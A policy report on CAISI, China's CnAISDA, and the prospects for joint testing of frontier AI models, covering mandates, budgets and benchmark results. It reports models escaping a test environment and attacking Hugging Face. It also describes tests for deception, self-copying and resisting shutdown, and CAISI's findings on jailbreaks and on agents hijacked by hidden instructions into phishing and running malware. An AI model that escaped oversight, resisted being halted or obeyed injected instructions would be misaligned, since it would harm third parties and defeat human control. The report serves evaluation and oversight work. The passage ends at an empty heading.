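# The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the China AI Safety and Development Association as counterparts

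## What are the two bodies, and why might they work together?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government office that tests advanced artificial intelligence models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. By October 2026 its official name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an order from President Trump that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. According to its NIST web page, titled with the new name, the office makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security. It also assesses foreign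 models.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight existing Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, that debuted in Paris in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) translates its Chinese name as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and finds no clear indication that it is a formal government office. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the fullest account, describes a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. It reports that the network does not test frontier models itself, though several of its members do.

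### The first AI safety institutes

Both bodies descend from the idea of an AI safety institute, a term Singer and colleagues use for a government-backed organisation responsible for reducing AI risks, sometimes catastrophic risks in particular. The first two institutes date from around the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British prime minister announced his country's institute on 26 October (Donelan, 2023, in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The United States announced its own at the summit and placed it within NIST (NIST, 2023). The US institute became CAISI in June 2025.

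The summit was about frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" in its definition, as well as some narrow systems with dangerous abilities. The models that fit this definition change as the technology advances. A frontier model from 2023 is ordinary now, so a body that wants to keep testing the frontier has to keep getting access to new models.

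An evaluation is a structured test of such a model. The testers set it tasks, record what it does and score the results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document of the British institute, contains four priorities for this work:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon
- effects on society, such as manipulation and biased outputs
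- the strength of the safeguards, which testers probe by trying to break them
- loss of control, where people can no longer effectively constrain what a system does

The testers assess loss-of-control risks by examining whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help, or adapt when people try to intervene.

Evaluations are better at finding dangerous capabilities than at ruling them out. A working attack on a piece of software during a test shows that the model can produce one. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. The UK government called this kind of underestimate the "evaluation-capability gap", and it said from the start that the institute would not aim to designate any system as "safe". Interpreting a pass therefore requires knowing how hard the testers tried.

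In the week that AI safety institutes came into being, China joined the discussion of AI risks at Bletchley but was not part of the plan to test for them. Its delegation, a group of academics under a vice minister of science and technology, joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the declaration. On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing, and ten countries and the EU agreed to collaborate on tests of the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among them. The participants wrote of working with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities".

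### The case for testing together

In a joint assessment, two bodies test the same model or the same risk by agreed methods, then compare or combine their results. The argument for the United States and China doing this is based on where the models are developed, how far the harm could spread, and who will trust the results.

Most frontier models come from the United States and China, so a testing arrangement that leaves out either country misses many of the models it should test. Nine of the ten companies whose leaders joined the Bletchley testing session were American or had an American parent, and the tenth was Mistral, of France. The absence of Chinese companies looks more significant now than it did then. Singer and colleagues take DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 as confirmation that Chinese frontier AI had become globally competitive. According to NIST, CAISI has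 since evaluated models from DeepSeek and from another Chinese company, Z.ai.

The harm can also cross borders. The Bletchley signatories, including China and the United States, agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature", and loss of control is perhaps the clearest example. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers regard this as the first real-world loss of control. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) records that other AI companies then disclosed worrying events of their own. The immediate damage from the OpenAI incident was limited, but the next attack over the internet could as easily hit a target in Shenzhen as one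 in New York. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer's government does not control where the copies run.

Working together could also help each side trust the other's test results. In 2023 the UK government noted that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and that outsiders could not verify the results. Trust is even harder to establish between rival governments. CAISI's tasks include looking for backdoors in the systems of "adversaries" and helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards, so officials in Beijing have an obvious reason to discount its conclusions about a Chinese model. Officials in Washington would presumably be just as doubtful if a Chinese laboratory declared a Chinese model safe. If both sides had agreed on the method and each could rerun the test, neither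 would have to take the other's word.

At least one senior figure in CnAISDA reasons the same way. At a workshop the network organised in Shanghai in July 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Yao named "long-horizon loss of control" as one of three major categories of frontier risk, alongside misuse and "cognitive erosion". He also said reproducible evaluations and open methods build trust, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

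One objection is that joint testing requires some of the trust it is supposed to produce. Chinese researchers argue that meaningfully assessing a system requires access to it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that in Washington this argument can easily sound like pressure for access to sensitive American technology. Meanwhile, US agencies' close work with American AI companies strengthens a belief in Beijing that those companies are becoming part of the national-security state.

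Another objection is that the tests can be secret. Testers need to know a good deal about building a weapon to find out whether a model would help someone build one, and no government will share that knowledge with a rival. Tests for loss of control look easier to share, since neither government gains from a system that escapes its own operators. But they still raise some of the same problem, because a serious test of whether a model can escape is partly a test of whether it can hack. OpenAI's models, for example, got out by hacking the infrastructure around the test.

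Officials also seem unlikely to begin with loss of control. Asia Society expects cooperation to start with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology, and to reach loss of control only "in the most optimistic scenario", so the risk with the best argument for joint work may be addressed last. Still, both governments are now considering AI risks. The September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement, but US officials had announced plans for a line for reporting AI incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries' dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

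### Five tests of a counterpart

A matching body abroad is usually called a "counterpart", but the term can be loose. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey that predates CnAISDA, uses it for government-linked Chinese institutions that do similar work to the American and British institutes, and by that definition China already had several.

Asia Society asks for more. It wants "counterpart capacity" on both sides, meaning institutions with comparable functions and enough authority and technical depth to sustain a discussion of frontier risk. It sees an "expertise–authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test models are often not the people with the power to make decisions. It looks across each government at technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political authorization, and finds no agency in either country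 that combines all five functions.

A body that only has to assess models with a foreign partner does not need to run industrial policy. A reasonable standard for that narrower job has five parts.

1. It has a mandate to assess models. Someone with power over the body has given it this job, and for the risk in question. CAISI plainly has a mandate to evaluate, but the risks that NIST gives as its focus are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, with no mention of loss of control.

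2. It has authority to speak for its government. This need not mean regulatory power: the British institute has never had responsibility for decisions to release a model. But if ministries at home can disown whatever the body agrees with its partner, the partner has little reason to agree to anything.

3. It has technical capacity, which means researchers who can design and run the tests, and the computing power to run them on. For scale, the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers by the spring of 2024, about six months after its founding, and had already tested public models for cyber, chemical and biological, and autonomous abilities. The figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (the institute took that name in 2025).

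4. It has access to models. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and testing it before the public can use it takes the developer's permission, known as pre-release access. CAISI could evaluate DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because both are open-weight. Chinese testers have no equivalent route into a closed American model.

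5. It has stable staff and funding. New models arrive every few months, and a joint test is worth most when the same people can repeat it. Neither body looks strong here. CnAISDA started out without dedicated staff or a budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and CAISI had no permanent leader in November 2026, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported.

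What the two bodies need depends on what they want to do together. Dialogue doesn't require a laboratory, but mainly people who understand the subject and whose governments listen to them. CnAISDA can supply such people. More than 70 participants, including members of conference delegations from the United States and the United Kingdom, attended its Shanghai workshop and discussed evaluation methods and the mutual recognition of standards.

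Joint testing would require close coordination. Suppose CAISI and a Chinese partner wanted to know whether a particular model would resist being stopped. They would first have to choose one version of the model, and each would need a copy of it or the same connection to it. They would write tasks in which a person tries to halt the model partway through a job, and agree in advance on what counts as resistance. Both teams would then run the tasks under the same conditions, because different tools or more attempts can change the score. If the scores differed, the teams would have to find out why. Someone would also have to decide which officials and companies could see the results.

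CnAISDA has no testers of its own. An observer at its Paris launch wrote in Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* that it was unlikely to take on evaluations in the short term. Some of its member institutions do have testers, but it is far from clear that a laboratory in Shanghai could commit the Chinese government to anything. Joint testing itself is workable. NIST lists joint tests by the American and British institutes, including one on a model before its release, but those were government bodies from allied countries, each with its own testers.

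Diplomats and White House national security staff led the first US–China government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to a lack of institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models. It thinks the new dialogue could push China to concentrate its testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA members with real powers, which would give CAISI a partner for testing.

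## Who controls CAISI, and what is it told to do?

CAISI's own position is insecure, partly because no statute establishes it. The Commerce Department set up its predecessor in 2023 and rewrote the mandate in 2025 without a vote in Congress, and a later secretary could rewrite it again. Since April 2026 the office has had three heads, the White House has reportedly ordered it to stop publishing its findings, and the president has given the most sensitive cyber testing to other agencies. A Chinese official considering working with CAISI would want to know who can overrule it, and that has changed during 2026.

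### From safety to standards

The US AI Safety Institute began with three goals, according to Longterm Wiki: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading safety practices, and supporting coordination among the people involved. The scientific work meant testing models and "red-teaming" them, or deliberately attacking them to find out how they fail. In February 2024 the institute founded a consortium of more than 200 members from universities, companies, advocacy groups and government to develop standards together. AI companies took part voluntarily. According to ABC News, the leading developers agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines.

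In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute and gave it new tasks, dropping the word "safety" from both the name and the task list. The announcement, reproduced by the science and technology policy nonprofit SSTI, makes CAISI industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and collaborative research. It also directs CAISI to develop guidelines to improve the security of AI systems.

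The second change of name came from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer that the agency has since revised to comply with the order, gives the order's number and title. The order seems to have changed little else for CAISI, since the task list on the NIST web page still closely follows the June 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

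Much of the practical work could carry over from the old mandate to the new one. A team that tested in 2024 whether a model could help with a cyberattack could run the same test today. But the old goals described a science to which almost anyone could contribute, while the new list is about American advantage. CAISI now compares US systems with those of adversaries, tracks the adoption of foreign systems, looks for "malign foreign influence" in them, and helps guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The list doesn't rule out testing a model together with a Chinese body, but it doesn't include it either, and CAISI would have to treat its partner's models as an adversary's.

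Loss of control may fall within CAISI's remit even though the list does not mention it, because the listed risks are only examples of "demonstrable risks". Before July 2026 an official could have dismissed a model escaping its operators as hypothetical, but that is much harder to do after the attack on Hugging Face.

Some people who care about AI risk saw the 2025 change favorably. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took the focus on vulnerabilities and model evaluation as a sign that the administration saw innovation and security as going together. He added that lawmakers now had to give CAISI enough resources and authority.

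A month after the renaming, in July 2025, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which has a longer list of jobs for CAISI. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, combined these with the tasks in Lutnick's announcement, sorted them into four groups and estimated what each would cost per year if CAISI did it properly:

- Bringing expertise into government ($3.5 million). CAISI would hire leading researchers, run hackathons, and work with outside research on interpretability (understanding the inner workings of models), control, and resistance to attack.
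- Developing evaluations and standards ($24.6 million). This covers tests for national-security risks, including backdoors in foreign systems, and standards for such things as secure government data centres.
- Monitoring AI and running the evaluations ($13.7 million). CAISI would regularly test American and foreign models, both open and closed, and study with the intelligence agencies how other countries use AI.
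- Distributing findings, shaping international standards and coordinating with industry ($10.2 million). Part of this is protecting American AI companies' intellectual property, and part is adding AI to industry's standards for handling incidents.

The incident work is under way. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a NIST presentation from May 2026, quotes the plan's passage on this work, which includes CAISI in a NIST-led effort to bring AI into standards and response frameworks.

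The item on control is the closest any of these lists comes to research on loss of control, and it looks like one of the first to be cut when money is short. The plan places that kind of research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. IFP estimates that a "limited" CAISI with $26 million a year, well above its current budget, could not spare a team to work with DARPA. The plan also isn't binding. As IFP points out, its instructions to agencies use "should" rather than "shall".

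### The chain of command

On paper, CAISI answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the secretary of commerce, who answers to the president. ABC News calls it "an independent division" of the department, but this arrangement seems to give it little independence. Lutnick rewrote the mandate himself. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that CAISI also renegotiated its earlier agreements with AI companies to fit his directives before it signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

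CAISI cannot license a model, block its release or order a developer to change it. Its task list gives it none of these powers, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. If CAISI finds a problem in testing, it can tell the company and the rest of the government, but it has to rely on others to act.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns for the job and fired him within days. *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (24matins, 2026) names Burns and reports that his successor, Chris Fall, then left without a public explanation. Fall had lasted three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 21 July 2026). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and ABC News reports that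 he still had both jobs in early November. Raman therefore reports to himself, and CAISI has no head whose only job is to argue for it.

CAISI may now also answer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried on 8 November, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI. Some critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

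A direct line to the White House could give CAISI the authority a foreign counterpart needs, because its commitments would be more likely to hold. But it would also make CAISI's test results look more political, giving the Chinese government another reason to distrust them. An informal arrangement may be the worst option, since a partner could not tell whether a CAISI official was speaking for NIST, the White House or only CAISI.

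### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The White House had already moved part of the testing elsewhere. Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", is about what the most advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The likely background is the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which IFP describes as a significant jump in models' ability to carry out large attacks on their own. IFP reports that within days the White House hurriedly formed a task force, and that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is in charge of defending critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks later.

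A letter by the Republican senator Ted Budd, Budd (2026), summarises how the order assigns the testing. With the request to companies for early access, the process has four steps:

1. The secretary of the Treasury and the directors of CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codes, develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capability of advanced models.
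2. The same agencies set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks developers to share powerful new models before they release them. Access is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days.
4. The director of the NSA decides when it is appropriate to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

The emergency meeting with the banks perhaps makes the Treasury's place among security agencies less surprising. The Commerce Department is not among the three leads. CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, so it probably could not have run a classified benchmark without a change to its tasks. It can still contribute, because NIST lists developing evaluation methods with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies as one of those tasks.

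The threshold also seems narrow. If it depends only on the cyber benchmark, a model could be dangerous in biology or hard to shut down and fall outside the definition because it was only mediocre at hacking. And since the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot check where the threshold is or whether a particular model has crossed it.

The rest of the arrangement is not public either. An official said in August that the administration had finished the framework for the testing, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined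 to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, sent the refusal letter.

Secrecy is easy to defend for the tests themselves but harder to defend for the rules of a voluntary scheme. In its proposals for strengthening the order, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify.

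In September Trump also asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that, as of early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

The order complicates the search for a Chinese counterpart. Asia Society expects cooperation to begin on subjects that include cybersecurity, but the US agencies with the most authority over cyber tests now include the NSA, an intelligence service. The NSA is not going to compare methods with a laboratory in Shanghai. CAISI could in principle, but it would not control the benchmark that the US government uses to decide which models matter.

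### The halt in publication

On 9 June, a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI amid growing national-security concerns. Budd's 26 June letter cites that article for reports that CAISI "has been directed to cease the publication" of its findings on frontier models.

Budd addressed the letter to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick, who is formally in charge of CAISI, received only a copy. The senator evidently thought the decision lay with the White House.

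His letter is friendly to the administration. He supports a role for the NSA and asks that CAISI be allowed to work alongside it and to publish its findings "to the extent possible". He argues that published findings help researchers and companies build better tests. He also argues that CAISI, through its reports, has shown the public how Chinese models compare with American ones and warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

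Three weeks later CAISI published an evaluation of a Chinese model. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, nine days after CAISI finished the work. In the same month CAISI and the British institute published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Budd's letter may or may not have influenced these decisions, but this was the kind of publication he had defended most warmly.

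The resumption does not seem to have lasted. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News still said the office had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of recent news has no evaluation of any model after Kimi K3. The list isn't conclusive, because it also leaves out GLM-5.2, but it fits the press reports.

CAISI has, however, continued to issue guidance on methods. Since its latest change of name, it has released key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, the stage at which OpenAI lost control of its models in July. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives 22 February 2027 as the deadline for comments.

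CAISI's record since June consists of two evaluations, both of Chinese models, and some guidance. A foreign partner could probably expect to discuss methods with CAISI, since it publishes them anyway. But the partner could not count on seeing results, especially for an American model, because a White House order can apparently stop them at short notice.

### Money and staff

The figures for CAISI's budget differ mostly because they measure different things. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) covers what Congress has provided and what some of its members want. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents the agency's request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. IFP adds up the money from all sources and estimates how much CAISI needs.

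| Amount per year | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for 2026, the same as in each of the two years before | FedScoop |
| $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half of a two-year loan of $10 million | IFP |
| $20 million | Funding in H.R. 9363, a bill to put CAISI into law | FedScoop |
| $28 million | NIST's request for 2027, up from $11 million | Gates and Szakal |
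| $84 million | Estimated cost of all the tasks in IFP's four groups, with support staff and computing | IFP |
| About $100 million | Estimate of the eventual need by Representative Jay Obernolte | FedScoop |

The $10 million and $15 million figures are therefore compatible. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal government technology, and covered the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. Unless something replaced it, CAISI has had only its appropriation since October. ABC News reported in November that the allocation was $10 million a year, which is consistent with this.

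The budget figures differ by $1 million in two places. NIST starts its 2027 request from a base of $11 million, although the 2026 appropriation was $10 million. IFP gives the request as $27 million, using the same base but an increase of $16 million instead of NIST's $17 million. NIST's own figure is the better one to use, though the difference is not important.

The administration's request would multiply CAISI's funding by about two and a half, partly to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats and to analyse frontier models from China. It would also cut funding for laboratory programmes at NIST, which houses CAISI, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Congress decides the actual funding, and in June the House and Senate were still working on their own versions.

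The larger estimates come from people who want CAISI to grow. IFP reached its $84 million by estimating the staff, computing and other costs of each task, after talking to evaluation organisations and looking at staffing in bodies such as the British institute. It also signed an April letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that asked Congress to increase the funding. The letter puts funding for all of NIST's AI work at $55 million, so most of that money goes to other parts of the agency. IFP suggests that NIST could move some of its funds to CAISI if Congress does not act.

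Still, $84 million is not extravagant by international standards. ABC News puts CAISI's allocation at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which would make the British budget roughly $80 million. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does. That comparison is less useful, because the cost of a test does not rise in proportion to the government's budget.

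Obernolte, a California Republican, gave his estimate at a House hearing in July. He had earlier proposed an amendment to raise the $20 million in his bill to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have supported the amendment. Kratsios told the same hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", and OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

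NIST's budget slides and its page about CAISI give no headcount, and ABC News says only that the division is "tiny" and has had departures. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for about 28 of them, with nothing left for computing, managers or contracts. That is fewer technical staff than the British institute had even in its first year. CAISI could have more if salaries are lower or other agencies lend people.

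More money would not solve the problem at once. Kratsios told the hearing that people with the skills to test models can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants talented people to join the government for "tours of duty", which would bring in current knowledge from the companies. But staff would also leave regularly, which would reduce the continuity that repeated joint tests need.

### Bills to put CAISI into law

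Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the office in statute. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026 as part of a package of AI bills, and in July Obernolte was still discussing the level of funding with the administration. The bill still has to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. Even then, Congress would probably have to appropriate the $20 million separately, as is usual for such bills.

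Senators from both parties have revived a bill on AI standards that would create a testbed programme and a prize competition, according to FedScoop's collection of CAISI news, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The EPIC Act would set up a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including fellowships and partnerships at CAISI. Its sponsors introduced it in the previous Congress and again in this one, and IFP considers its passage uncertain.

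Obernolte's bill matters most for long-term work with another country. A statute would make it harder for a new secretary to abolish CAISI or change its job, so a foreign partner could expect the office to exist after the next election. The statute would not necessarily protect CAISI's ability to publish its findings. The reported order to stop publishing came from the White House, and a law that establishes an office can still leave the president free to decide what it makes public.

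## What can CAISI test?

CAISI can download an open-weight model but needs the developer's permission to test a closed one. It can therefore study Z.ai's best model more freely than OpenAI's, though it usually has to wait until Z.ai releases the weights.

### Agreements with American developers

The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements let the government evaluate a model before its public release, assess it again afterward, and do other research with the developer. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

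Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to write an attack on a web browser, the tester learns that the safeguard works but not whether the model could have written the attack.

Developers train models to refuse some requests and add separate filters, called system-level safeguards, that block dangerous requests or answers. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI measured the abilities of three American models (Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) with the filters off but the trained refusals still in place. The scores are probably closer to the models' full abilities than any a member of the public could get, but refusals may still have lowered them somewhat.

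NIST's announcement sets no minimum testing period, doesn't specify which version of a model a company must supply, and states no penalty for refusing. A company could hand over a model a few days before launch, or only the version with every filter on, and CAISI would have no power to demand more time or a different version.

Evaluators from other parts of the government may join the tests. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) states that the testing will take place in classified environments, but NIST says only that the agreements "support" classified testing, which is not a commitment to do it.

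Little of this work is public. Most of the recent published scores for American models appear in reports about Chinese models, where CAISI includes them for comparison.

### Testing without permission

The assessment of GLM-5.2 is the best-documented example of CAISI testing a model without its developer's help. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished three weeks later. The work went roughly like this:

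1. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers, without touching Z.ai's service.
2. It chose a compressed version of the model, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers, and it used the settings that Z.ai recommends.
3. It repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published results, to check that it had set up the model properly.
4. It ran its own tests. On longer tasks the model worked as an agent, which means that it could use software tools, read the results and try again, within a fixed budget of computation.
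5. It combined the scores statistically with those of earlier models.

The budget keeps the comparison fair, but the scores may understate what the model could do for an attacker with the money to run it for longer.

CAISI warns that tests through the companies' own services might give different results from tests on downloaded copies, especially for security and safeguards, because a company can add filters that a downloaded copy lacks.

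CAISI had less freedom with Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and the British institute published their assessment on 23 July, so they were probably using a copy that someone else hosted. NIST says they ran only selected cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability is based on a single benchmark, or standard set of test tasks.

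### The Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the testers ran the weights locally rather than through the vendor's service. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

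DeepSeek did much worse on security. With a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents based on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

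In November 2025 CAISI compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with three of the same American models. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. That seems a little ungenerous, since the score on CVE-Bench, a cyber test, rose from 37% to 51%, and Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. The model was much more censored in Chinese, agreeing with about 26% of Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% in English.

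By its 1 May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI was expressing the gap in months. CAISI (2026) compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months.

The eight months come from an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

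p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds of success about 14 times those of V4 Pro, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The American model closest to V4 Pro's level was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

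A single number is convenient, but it treats ability as one quantity, and the Chinese models don't fit that assumption very well. They are nearly level with American models on science and mathematics questions and well behind on long practical tasks. CAISI's scores from July 2026, in percent, show the pattern:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
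| ExploitBench (building attacks on browser software) | 21 | not tested | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39 | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software bugs) | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
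| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96 | 96 | 97 | 96 | 98 |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, though it leads V4 Pro only slightly in these scores. It performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as well in cyber as Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

GLM-5.2 also did far better on security than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. CAISI selected the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each situation, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI's automated system did develop attacks that succeeded. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of these than other open-weight models, but fewer than the American models.

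Kimi K3 was stronger again in cyber. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, though it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The most capable American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The testers also had Kimi K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that both countries' cyber trend lines are rising, so a model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous.

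Kimi K3 was followed on NIST's list of CAISI's publications by another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026. CAISI therefore seems to have kept publishing about Chinese models for longer than the press reports of a halt suggest.

### Are the comparisons fair?

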